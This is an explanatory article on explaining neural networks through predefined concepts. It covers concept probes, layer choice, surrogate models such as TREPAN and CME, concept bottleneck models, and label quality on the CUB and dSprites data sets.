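# Explaining neural networks with predefined concepts: concept probes, layer choice and surrogate models

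## What it means to explain a network through predefined concepts

A neural network that classifies photographs of birds takes in pixel values and outputs the name of a species. Its layers are successive processing stages that each turn one list of numbers into the next. The list that a layer produces for a given photograph is that layer's activations. A person learns nothing from reading this list, because its entries have no labels such as "red wing". Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI research that describes networks in terms people already use, such as colours, textures, body parts or clinical signs. In one form, a person specifies the concepts in advance, and the analyst then finds out how much of the network's behaviour those concepts account for.

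Suppose the list has two concepts, wing colour and beak shape. A person labels some photographs with both. The analyst runs these photographs through the network, stores the activations, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict wing colour from the activations of one layer. The analyst trains a separate probe for beak shape. If the wing-colour probe also does well on new photographs, wing colour is decodable from that layer. Decodable means only that the activations contain the information, which the network may not use.

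The analyst then fits a simple model, called a surrogate, that receives only the predicted wing colour and beak shape and has to reproduce the network's output. It may be a logistic regression, which gives each concept a weight for each species and adds up the weights, or a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions. For example, a tree might classify a bird with a red wing and a cone-shaped beak as a cardinal. The surrogate should reproduce the network's errors too, so if the network labels a certain sparrow as a finch, a good surrogate does the same. Fidelity is the share of photographs on which the surrogate and the network agree.

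### The claim under test

Write f for the trained network, so that f(x) is the species it outputs for photograph x. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, call f concept-decomposable if two simpler functions, applied one after the other, approximate it well:

f(x) ≈ q(p(x))

Here p maps an input to its concept values and q maps concept values to an output. Nobody knows beforehand whether a given network has this property, so the analysis is a test. The analyst builds a concept predictor p̂ out of probes and a surrogate q̂, chains them into an extracted model f̂(x) = q̂(p̂(x)), and counts agreements on n inputs held back from training:

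fidelity = (1/n) · Σ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

The term 1[·] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Replacing f(xᵢ) with the true label yᵢ gives task accuracy. If a network classifies 83% of bird photographs correctly, a perfect copy of it also classifies 83% correctly and makes the same mistakes. An extracted model that scored higher would identify birds better but explain the network less well, because it would disagree with the network on some photographs.

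Kazhdan and colleagues set no threshold for "well", so decomposability is a matter of degree. It also depends on the list of concepts. With six possible wing colours and four beak shapes there are 24 combinations, and q can therefore name at most 24 species, however cleverly the analyst fits it. If the network tells 200 species apart, most of its behaviour is out of reach from the start. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, give this limit a formal name, the model completeness error. In the notation used here it is the smallest error any permitted q could reach:

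completeness error = inf over q of RMSE(f, q∘p)

RMSE is the root mean squared difference between the two outputs, and q∘p means p followed by q. The quantity distinguishes a concept list that lacks the necessary information from a surrogate that is too simple to use that information. A list can also include too much. If it contains "is a cardinal" and a similar entry for every other species, any bird classifier is decomposable and the explanation is uninformative.

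High fidelity means that the surrogate's outputs closely match the network's, but the two can reach the same output in different ways. The network might recognise a cardinal by its crest while the surrogate uses the red wing, and measuring fidelity will not reveal the difference as long as crests and red wings occur together in the data. Faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation reflects the computation inside the network, is a different property and requires separate evidence.

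### Where the method came from

The surrogate model is the oldest part of this approach. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a neural network. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data further down the tree because every split divides the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and labelling them with the network's outputs. Craven and Shavlik already reported fidelity, or how often the tree agrees with the network, separately from accuracy. On four data sets, trees with at most 15 internal nodes agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. On the heart-disease data, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the extracted tree 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for a tree that the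 standard learner C4.5 grew directly from the data. The idea has changed little since. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, defines a surrogate as an interpretable model trained to approximate a "teacher" and lists TREPAN among the early examples.

Craven and Shavlik's data sets had between 13 and 64 input features, and a person could understand a single one, such as how a member of Congress voted on a bill. A single pixel in a photograph means little by itself. A tree that splits on the brightness of one pixel out of tens of thousands may imitate the network quite well without helping anyone understand it. A useful surrogate for an image network therefore needs inputs that people can understand more easily than pixels.

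*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method for reading concepts out of a network's activations. The user defines a concept by example, say with a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents "striped". The TCAV score for a class, such as zebras, is the fraction of its images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for the class.

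Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, dealt with a more basic matter: whether to look for a concept in one unit or in many. Earlier studies had matched concepts to single filters, the pattern detectors that make up a layer of an image network. Net2Vec instead weights all K filters of a layer:

probability of the concept = σ(b + w₁a₁ + … + w_K a_K)

In this formula, aₖ is the average activation of filter k over the image, b and the weights w are learned in training, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Fong and Vedaldi fitted such detectors for 1,189 concepts, mainly on AlexNet, an early image classifier. On average, the combinations of filters beat the best single filters, and for some colours they did up to four times as well. This result is the main reason for giving a probe a whole layer as input. According to the 2024 review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*,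 linear models of this kind remained the basis of nearly all later methods for analysing already trained networks with given concepts.

Neither TCAV nor Net2Vec gives a rule for predicting a network's output from concepts. A TCAV score shows that stripes matter for "zebra", but not what the network predicts when a picture contains both stripes and wheels. Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019) derived such rules in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*. They trained binary concept classifiers on one layer of ResNet50, another image network, discarded those with accuracy below 0.75, and fitted a decision tree to predict the network's own output from the remaining concepts. With four classes (flower, dog, car, person), a tree five levels deep agreed with the network about 91% of the time. In this tree, a wheel leads to "car", and an eyebrow without a wheel leads to "person".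 However, these four classes are easy to tell apart, and agreement was lower on the full set of eight.

All the concepts in that tree came from the same layer. Chyung and colleagues ran the procedure separately on each of four layers, and suggested pooling the best classifiers from all of them as future work. CME (Concept-based Model Extraction) does draw on several layers, choosing for each concept the layer from which a probe predicts it with the fewest errors. Kazhdan and colleagues argue that layers hold more abstract properties the closer they are to the output, so using a single layer forces an unnecessary compromise. CME also treats a concept such as shape as one property with several values, whereas separate probes for "is a square", "is an ellipse" and so on could find both shapes in one image. It can work with concept labels for only a small part of the training data.

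### Retraining the network instead

In the same year, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that have to use predefined concepts, instead of looking for concepts in a finished network. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a training penalty when a unit departs from its concept's label. Everything after that layer receives only the predicted concepts. In the terms used above, a concept bottleneck model satisfies f(x) = q(p(x)) by construction, so this equality does not need to be tested.

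The bottleneck versions lost little or no accuracy. In identifying bird species, the standard network had an error rate of 17.5% and the best bottleneck version 19.9%. In grading knee x-rays for arthritis, the bottleneck versions did at least as well as the standard one. They also let a user intervene. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that one value and see the grade change.

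But the bottleneck model is a different network trained on the same data, so someone who wants to know how a system already in use arrives at its outputs learns little from it. Koh and colleagues' training method also needs concept labels for all the training data, whereas CME uses a fraction of the labels to train L × k small classifiers, for L layers and k concepts.

The two groups disagreed about what an ordinary network contains. In slides on CME, Kazhdan and colleagues start from the premise that networks trained without any concept labels still learn the relevant concepts. Koh and colleagues doubted this and reported measurements on birds, where linear probes on their standard network reached an average F1 score (a measure that balances missed concepts against false alarms) of 0.77, against 0.92 for concepts read from a bottleneck. Part of that gap seems to come from their choice of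 layer. They had probed only a fully connected layer close to the output, and CME later scored 0.86 on a similar network by choosing among layers. Their other objection to probe-based interpretations, which they called "suggestive but fraught", is harder to answer. Even a probe that predicts a concept well doesn't show how to change that concept alone inside the network, which makes it hard to test whether the concept affects the output.

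Some methods sit between these positions. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, covered in the overview of the thesis *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), fit a bottleneck to an already trained network without retraining it from scratch. The result can look just like a surrogate. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for classifying explanation methods, distinguishes a rule taken from a surrogate tree, which approximates another model, from a rule in a model that predicts by rules, which is the mechanism itself. The question of how well a rule matches the network therefore arises only for the surrogate.

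### Discovering concepts instead of listing them

Other methods don't need a predefined list of concepts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the leading example, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will correspond to a concept. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, count these autoencoders among the important tools for finding concepts without labels in large models.

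An analyst working with predefined concepts starts with a list of concepts and searches for them in the network's activations. Concept discovery starts with patterns in the activations, and a person then has to work out what each pattern means, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends sparse autoencoders for finding unknown concepts, describes concepts as inputs to the first kind of task and outputs of the second. It concedes that sparse autoencoders may do worse than simpler methods when the concept is known beforehand. For an auditor checking whether a bird classifier relies on wing colour, a probe is the more direct tool, but it can't find a property that nobody listed, such as the branch the bird sits on.

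### The two test beds

Kazhdan and colleagues tried CME on two data sets that differ in how much anyone knows about the right answer.

dSprites, which Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, released for a different kind of research, consists of small black-and-white images of a single drawn shape. A program generated them from six factors: colour (always white), shape (square, ellipse or heart), scale (six sizes), rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Every combination occurs once, which makes 737,280 images. Kazhdan and colleagues thinned out the rotations and positions and kept 36,864. On these they trained two networks with the same design, three convolutional layers followed by two dense ones. In Task 1 the output is the shape. In Task 2 it is the combination of shape and scale, which gives 3 × 6 = 18 classes. Both networks classify 100% of the held-out images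 correctly.

Because the labels follow from the factors by definition, an analyst knows which concepts each network must have learned and can check whether the procedure finds them. This check is lenient, because in Task 1 the concept to be found is the label the network was trained on, and in Task 2 the label only combines two concepts. Success on dSprites shows that the procedure works when the network is decomposable, but not whether networks usually are.

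CUB is closer to real use. In *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr. Crowdworkers marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, one of which covers 15 belly colours. The attributes came from an online tool for identifying birds, so they are ones that birdwatchers use. The individual marks are noisy because each came from one person with no special knowledge of birds. Koh and colleagues therefore gave every bird the majority value for its species and dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species. That left 112 concepts, which CME also uses.

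The vote removes noise, but it also makes each label describe the species instead of the photograph. A female gets the same labels as the male even if her plumage differs, and a bird whose wings are out of view is still labelled with a wing colour. A probe could do well on such labels by recognising the species and predicting the values assigned to it.

The bird network is an Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, trained first on the large photo collection ImageNet and then on CUB. It classifies the species correctly in 82.7% of held-out photographs. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the maintainers of CUB warn that some of its images also occur in ImageNet. For CME, the more important difference from dSprites is that nobody knows which of the 112 concepts this network relies on, or whether they are sufficient. The extracted model reproduced the dSprites networks' predictions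 almost perfectly, and the bird network's predictions on about three in four photographs.

### The procedure, step by step

1. A person fixes the list of concepts and labels some inputs with their values.
2. The analyst runs the inputs through the finished network, which stays unchanged, and stores the activations of every layer along with the final outputs.
3. For each concept and each layer, the analyst trains a probe on the labelled examples.
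4. For each concept, the analyst keeps the probe from the layer where it can best be read. Together these probes form the concept predictor p̂.
5. Further tests establish whether the network really holds each concept, and whether its output depends on it. CME itself goes straight from step 4 to step 6.
6. The analyst applies p̂ to the training inputs, pairs the predicted concepts with the network's outputs, and fits a logistic regression or a decision tree q̂ to the pairs.
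7. On held-out inputs, the analyst measures the fidelity of q̂(p̂(x)) and, where it is low, looks for the cause.
8. Someone reads the surrogate and judges whether a person can follow it well enough to predict what the network will do.

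## Choosing the concepts and labelling examples

The analysis starts with a list of concepts and some inputs labelled for them. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot later because they look like facts about the network. For example, when a probe fails to predict wing colour, the network may lack that information, or the labels may be wrong.

### Two requirements on the list

The concepts must be sufficient, meaning that two inputs with the same concept values always get the same output. They must also be learnable, meaning that a classifier can work out their values from the input. For example, a bird's song would help to identify its species, but a photograph does not contain it.

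Before training any probe, an analyst can test whether the concepts are sufficient by fitting a classifier that predicts the output from the true concept labels. If it does badly, the concept list is too short or the classifier is too simple. Kazhdan and colleagues ran this test on CUB. A logistic regression on the 112 concepts predicted the right species for 96.4% of held-out photographs, and the 32 concepts with the largest weights were enough for over 96%. The test is unnecessary on dSprites because shape and scale define the classes.

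Their classifier predicted the true species. To explain a network, it is better to predict the network's own output, including its errors, but this lowers the highest achievable accuracy on CUB. All CUB photographs of a species have the same concept labels, so a classifier that takes only these labels as input must predict the same class for all of them. The network's predictions vary within a species, because it misclassifies 17.3% of photographs. If its most common prediction for each species is correct, even perfect concept values would reproduce only about 83% of its outputs. Predicted concepts can exceed that figure only if they differ from the labels.

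A first check on whether a concept can be learned is to count its examples. Koh and colleagues dropped attributes found in fewer than ten species because, as *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) explains, so few positive examples make a concept hard to predict. A more demanding check is to train a separate network on the concept labels and measure its accuracy. Kazhdan and colleagues used Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model for this, treating its performance as an upper bound on what could be learned from the photographs. Species predictions from its concepts were 75.7% accurate, compared with 96.4% from the true concept labels, and accuracy rose considerably when Kazhdan and colleagues replaced predicted concept values with true ones. They concluded that the necessary concept information was "not learnable from the data", but this conclusion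 depends on how the labels were produced.

### What the CUB labels record

Koh and colleagues set each label by majority vote within the species, so anyone who knows a bird's species can fill in all 112 values without looking at the bird.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the cleaned labels with the original marks for each photograph. The two agree in about 82% of cases, or about 84% counting only the marks that workers were most certain of. Some of the disagreement comes from workers' mistakes, and the rest comes from parts of the bird hidden in the photograph and from differences within a species that the vote removed. A classifier that followed the original marks perfectly would therefore score only about 82% against the cleaned labels. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models scored about 97%, and Saralajew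 and colleagues argue that models can score so far above 82% only by using cues to the species.

They also repeated the sufficiency test with the original marks for the same 112 concepts. A small neural network, the best of three kinds of classifier, identified 37.5% of species correctly. This figure is probably too low, since each mark comes from a single worker and some are wrong. But the gap between 37.5% and 96.4% suggests that much of Kazhdan and colleagues' result came from the lookup table. Their replacement experiment has the same weakness, because each "true" value they inserted also carried information about the species.

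Cleaning the labels also affects which parts of an image a classifier learns to use. Saralajew and colleagues trained concept detectors that processed only one small patch of the photograph at a time, and checked whether the strongest response fell near the right body part. With the cleaned labels, it did so in 80% of cases for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts, because the detectors often used the head, which is distinctive for the species, to predict the colour of the body. With the original labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

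The knee x-rays do not have this problem. Radiologists assessed the concepts separately for each image, so two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different concept labels.

### One concept with several values, or several yes-or-no concepts

An analyst can treat shape in dSprites as one concept with three values or as three concepts ("is a square", "is an ellipse" and "is a heart"). Three separate probes can return eight combinations of answers, but only three of these combinations describe a possible image. The other five, such as "no" to all three shapes, give the surrogate an input that never occurs among the true labels. Splitting concepts also takes more computation, since shape and scale together then need nine probes per layer instead of two.

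One remedy is to keep only the value with the highest predicted probability, as Kazhdan and colleagues did when they compared Net2Vec with CME. This gives a single answer, but probabilities from separately trained probes may not be comparable. Net2Vec predicted the relevant dSprites concepts much less accurately than CME. It is unclear how much of that gap is due to the split, because Net2Vec also uses a single layer and averages each filter over the whole image.

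Yes-or-no concepts are better when several values can be true at once, as with a black and white wing. CUB already has such concepts, with wing colour split into one concept for red, another for brown, and so on (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021). Kazhdan and colleagues used these concepts unchanged, and CME's advantage over Net2Vec almost disappeared, with average F1 scores of 0.863 and 0.859 respectively.

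### How many examples to label

For dSprites, Kazhdan and colleagues used 100 randomly chosen labelled images. So few were enough partly because they trained the probes by label spreading, which passes labels on to unlabelled examples with similar activations. For CUB, they used 15 photographs per species, or 3,000 of the 5,994 training photographs. Labelling these takes less work than the number suggests, because the labels for one photograph of a species also apply to the other 14. Kazhdan and colleagues reported that these numbers "worked well in practice" and left a closer study for later.

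The figures for language models are more detailed and mostly use AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that 90 labelled examples gave an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.89 on six models. With 450 examples the range was 0.88 to 0.94, and doubling to 900 added only 0.01 to 0.02.

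Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared three concepts on Gemma-3-27B-IT, using conversations written by four other language models. The table gives the number of examples after which no further doubling raised AUROC by more than 0.01. The last column shows how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation performed on the other kinds.

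| Concept | Examples until gains level off | AUROC on other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 110–170 | 0.98 |
| The reply could harm a person | 110–350 for three of the four generators | 0.86 |
| The reply follows the instruction | 350 or more | 0.80 |

Within a single kind of conversation, all three concepts were about equally easy to learn, with 7 to 11 examples bringing half of the possible improvement. The instruction concept needs more data because a reply can fail to follow an instruction in many ways, such as refusing without reason or contradicting a document the user supplied, and examples of one failure help little with another. The choice of generator, probed model and prompt together explained less than 10% of the variation in how quickly probes learned. So before deciding how many examples to label, an analyst can list the kinds of input a concept covers,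 train a probe on one kind and test it on the rest. If the probe does badly on the others, each kind needs its own labelled examples.

### Pairs of sentences that differ in one concept

A text probe can learn the wording of its examples instead of the concept. If all the ambitious sentences are about start-ups and the others are about gardening, a probe that detects start-ups will get every label right. Contrastive pairs are meant to prevent this. Each pair has two texts that are as similar as possible, except that only one contains the concept.

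Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built such pairs for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two sentences with the structure of each template, one with the concept and one without. In one template, a Miss Anstice wants the girls to understand something. GPT-4o turned this into a sentence about Jake, who aims to reach a million followers this year, and another about Sarah, who needs her followers to see something. A separately prompted model then relabelled all the sentences, and they kept only pairs with opposite labels. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept, far more than a probe seems to need, judging by Checkervarty's curves.

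Most of the labels for these pairs can still be guessed from vocabulary, and words like "aim" and "reach" may be enough. As a baseline, Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged Llama-3-8B's word vectors before any layer had processed them. This average contains no information about word order or context, yet a probe trained on it detected ambition with 87% accuracy. Probes on the last token (a word or piece of a word) reached 91% in a middle layer and 92% in the final one. The deeper layers do seem to add some information. In 50 longer stories where only two sentences expressed the concept, the output of the last-token probe tracked where the concept appeared, whereas a running average over all words did not.

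Checkervarty's test data are stricter. In three of the four test sets for harmful replies, each request appears once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that reacts only to the topic scores at chance. Analysts who write their own pairs can train a classifier on word counts alone before probing the network. If it predicts the concept well, the pairs need rewriting. Shuffling the labels, a common control for probes, does not reveal this problem because it also breaks the link between label and wording.

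### Where the labels come from

People can label any concept they can recognise, but labelling takes time and people disagree about the labels. The students who checked labels for Abdelwahab and colleagues found some of the sentences quite subjective. Software can reduce the work by helping to choose which examples to label next. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which a user labels image patches, a small classifier learns from them, and its scores help the user pick the next patches. Patches that the classifier misclassified with high confidence were especially useful. Users needed fewer labels than with random selection.

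An analyst can also use labels from an existing data set. Broden, for example, is a large set of images annotated with objects, parts, textures and colours. A probe learns "striped" from Broden images and then predicts it for the images the analyst cares about. The third option is to have a model label the images. CLIP, a vision-language model, scores how well an image matches a phrase. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text prompts, marks a concept as present if it finds a matching region with enough confidence.

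In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong with borrowed and model-made labels. Their models place linear concept predictors on top of an unchanged network, much like the concept predictor p̂ here.

### When the labelled images come from elsewhere

Stripes on a fabric sample look different from stripes on a bird. A probe may do well on the data set it learned from and badly on the images under analysis, even if "striped" means the same in both. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a known bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which deals with transferring classifiers between data sets:

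error on the task images ≤ error on the borrowed images + ½d + Ω + λ

Here d measures how different the two sets of images are, Ω allows for the limited number of examples, and λ is the combined error of the best single probe for both sets. If the concept means the same in both, λ should be close to zero. To estimate d, the analyst trains another classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations. If its error rate is ε, then

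d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

When the classifier does no better than chance, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. When it makes no mistakes, d is 2 and the term ½d equals 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, because the error cannot exceed 1 anyway. It is more useful for comparing candidate data sets than for predicting an error rate, and it does not require concept labels for the task images.

They tested this on Elements, a synthetic data set of simple objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture. Across pairs of image sets, the correlation between d and the actual loss in accuracy was above 0.9, and with CUB and Broden it was above 0.85. In the CUB and Broden experiment, the positive examples came from one data set and the negative ones from the other, so a probe could partly succeed by recognising the data set. The same can happen when someone borrows only the positive examples from another data set.

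### Random and systematic label errors

Labelling the task images with a model avoids the shift, but the labels will contain errors. Whether these do harm depends on whether they follow a pattern. Take a linear probe that outputs a probability ĉ from activations a. Write c̃ for the model's label and c* for the true one. Training on the model's labels ends when the average of (ĉ − c̃)·a is zero. Measured against the true labels, the corresponding average is

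mean[(ĉ − c*)·a] = mean[(ĉ − c̃)·a] + mean[(c̃ − c*)·a]

The first term on the right is zero because training has finished, which leaves the average product of label error and activations. If this is also zero, the probe is as good as one trained on true labels. It is zero when the labels are correct or when their errors are unrelated to the activations. If a model labels every picture of water as containing a boat, its errors correlate with the activations for water, and the probe learns to detect water.

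Random flips of yes-or-no labels do not quite meet this condition, because a true "yes" can only become a "no", and a true "no" can only become a "yes". If both flips happen equally often, the ideal probe becomes less confident, but its probabilities stay on the same side of one half, so its yes-or-no answers do not change.

On Elements, where the true concepts are known, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concept predictors from different sources. They then identified the object from the predicted concepts, using either a classifier fitted to those predictions, as a surrogate is, or the fixed rule that is correct for true concepts. With 36 classes, chance accuracy is about 3%.

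| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on task images | Fitted classifier | Fixed correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

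The fitted classifier is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy doesn't reveal bad labels. Even concepts chosen at random can support accurate predictions. With the fixed rule, accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, and by 46 when the labels came from CLIP. Concept accuracy can also mislead. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any given image, and a predictor that misses nearly every concept that is present still gets most labels right. This probably explains why Grounding DINO scored 85% even though it often failed to detect concepts that were there.

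The vision models had learned from natural images, so coloured shapes on a white background are unusually hard for them. But their errors on the first 50 CUB concepts also correlated with the network's activations, unlike random errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling models by the strength of this correlation. On Elements, that would favour Grounding DINO, which had the weakest correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), even though its labels did worst under the fixed rule. The differences are small, and the correlation does not measure the number of errors.

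Text labels raise the same issue. Abdelwahab and colleagues refined their labelling prompt until the model agreed with people on more than 90% of at least 360 hand-labelled sentences. That limits the number of errors, but the remaining ones could all involve the same kind of sentence. Checkervarty used two language models as judges, kept only examples on which both agreed with the intended label, and checked 30–40% of them by hand. An analyst can also use such a hand-labelled sample to see which examples the labelling model gets wrong and test whether those errors correlate with the activations.

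## Training a probe for each concept at each layer

The analyst needs to run each concept-labelled input through the network only once to store the activations of every layer. The analyst then trains a probe for each concept at each layer, which makes L × k probes for L layers and k concepts. The dSprites networks have five layers and five of the six factors vary, so there are 25 probes. On CUB, 112 concepts and ten layers would need 1,120. The probes are small, so this takes little computation. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) probed language models to tell correct answers from invented ones. Scoring every layer on 5,000 examples took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

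### Turning a layer's activations into one list

A probe takes one list of numbers per input, always of the same length, but many layers produce several lists. A convolutional layer produces one for each position in the image, containing a value for each filter. A transformer, the design behind most language models and many newer image models, produces one for each token, which in an image is a small square patch.

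The usual solution for images is to average over positions. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) probed a transformer that recognises individual gorillas in camera-trap photographs, looking for the animals' sex and age, in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* Each layer produces 201 lists of 768 numbers, one for each of 196 patches and 5 extra tokens, which they averaged into a single list. Averaging over a different selection of tokens made no difference to their probes.

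Averaging works less well when a concept occupies only a small part of the input. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting concepts from the activations of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, averaging all tokens gave an F1 score of 0.67, while scoring each token separately and using only the few highest scores gave 0.83. On texts labelled for emotions, the figures were 0.28 and 0.45.

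For text, many analysts use the last token, because in most language models it is the only one whose activations can draw on the whole text. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, tested 19 ways of combining tokens on 17 concepts in three language models. The last token reached an average AUROC of 0.764, the mean of all tokens 0.770, and the best method, which works with windows of tokens, 0.780. The first token, a start marker that is the same for every text, scored 0.50, which is chance. For moderately difficult concepts, such as toxicity and frustration, the best method beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11. However, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than the maximum over all tokens. Truth and sentiment usually depend on the whole text, unlike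 a dog in a photograph, which takes up only a few patches.

The resulting list still has hundreds or thousands of entries, often more than there are labelled examples. An analyst can compress it with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most, but the concept may lie along other directions. In Lee and colleagues' models, the direction that separated correct from invented answers accounted for less than 3% of the total variance, and compressing about 4,000 dimensions to 100 with a similar method lowered AUROC from 0.952 to 0.929. A method that uses the labels to pick just three dimensions did better than the full activations with 200 or fewer labelled examples, but worse with 500 or more.

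Compression can also harm a probe's performance on new kinds of data. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on trivia questions to detect whether a language model had answered correctly. A probe using 64 of the original 2,304 dimensions kept 85% of its above-chance performance on similar questions but only 56% on questions about obscure subjects. Compression is therefore mainly worth trying when labels are scarce.

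### Logistic regression and regularisation

For a yes-or-no concept, a logistic-regression probe computes

ĉ = σ(w·a + b)

This has the same form as Net2Vec's formula, with a for the whole list of activations and w for the weights, one per entry. For a concept with several values, each value v has its own weights, and the probe divides the total probability among the values:

probability of v = exp(w_v·a + b_v) / Σ_u exp(w_u·a + b_u)

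In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) used this version of the probe, which always gives a single answer, at every layer of several language models to predict which of five personality traits a questionnaire item measures.

Training a yes-or-no probe means finding the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) · Σ [cᵢ log ĉᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − ĉᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

The first part is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second part is the regularisation, which penalises large weights with strength λ. Without it, a probe with more weights than examples can nearly always separate the training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Scaling up all the weights then keeps lowering the first part, so the weights grow without limit and the probe fits accidental details of the training examples. The squared penalty (L2) shrinks all the weights. An alternative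 penalty, the sum of their absolute values (L1), sets many of them to exactly zero.

The penalty's effect depends on the data. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a strong L2 penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952. In Nolting and colleagues' experiments with gorillas, changing the penalty's strength moved AUROC by only 0.008 on average in the second half of the network, and a strong penalty made the probes worse in the earliest layers. The results probably differ because Nolting and colleagues had tens of thousands of photographs for 768 weights, while Lee and colleagues had about 4,000 to 20,000 examples for about 4,000 weights.

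A λ that suits one network may be useless for another, because activations differ greatly in size. In the layers that Sadeghi and Becker probed, the average variance of an entry was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Analysts therefore often rescale every entry to the same variance first, computing the scale from the training examples only. They then try several values of λ and keep the one that does best on examples kept out of training. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried ten values in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They set aside a fifth of the labelled examples when they had more than 128, and when they had 13 to 128 they divided them into six parts and held back each part in turn.

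### Rare concepts

If only 5% of photographs show a crest, a probe that always predicts "no crest" is 95% accurate. To prevent this, an analyst can discard negative examples until the classes are equal in size, or keep them all and give each positive example more weight in the loss.

Keeping the surplus negative examples is better when positive examples are very scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise spam from between 1 and 10 spam emails. Using 1,750 ordinary emails, instead of only as many as there were spam emails, raised AUROC by 0.045 on average for the five best probes. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the advantage disappeared. With 1 to 10 spam emails, the advantage was smaller, at 0.012, when they tested the probes on text messages instead of emails.

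Both remedies make a probe predict a rare concept too often, since it learns as if half of all inputs contained the concept. AUROC does not reveal this, because it depends only on how the probe ranks the examples. But the surrogate takes the predicted values as input, so it helps to set the cut-off between "yes" and "no" on data in which the concept is as common as in normal use.

### Testing on held-out data

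The gorilla probes for sex scored a perfect 1.00 on their training photographs and at most 0.91 on other gorillas. Nolting and colleagues had put all photographs of each animal on the same side of the split. A random split could have let a probe recognise an individual and repeat its label. Polar bears posed a similar problem, because two of the zoos in the data had only females and a probe could recognise the enclosure. Nolting and colleagues therefore held out whole zoos, although the test set for their best result contained only two bears. For text, *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends keeping sentences built from the same template together.

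Kazhdan and colleagues' test on CUB does not rule out probes that recognise the species instead of the concept, because the held-out photographs show the same 200 species as the training photographs. Holding out whole species would expose such probes.

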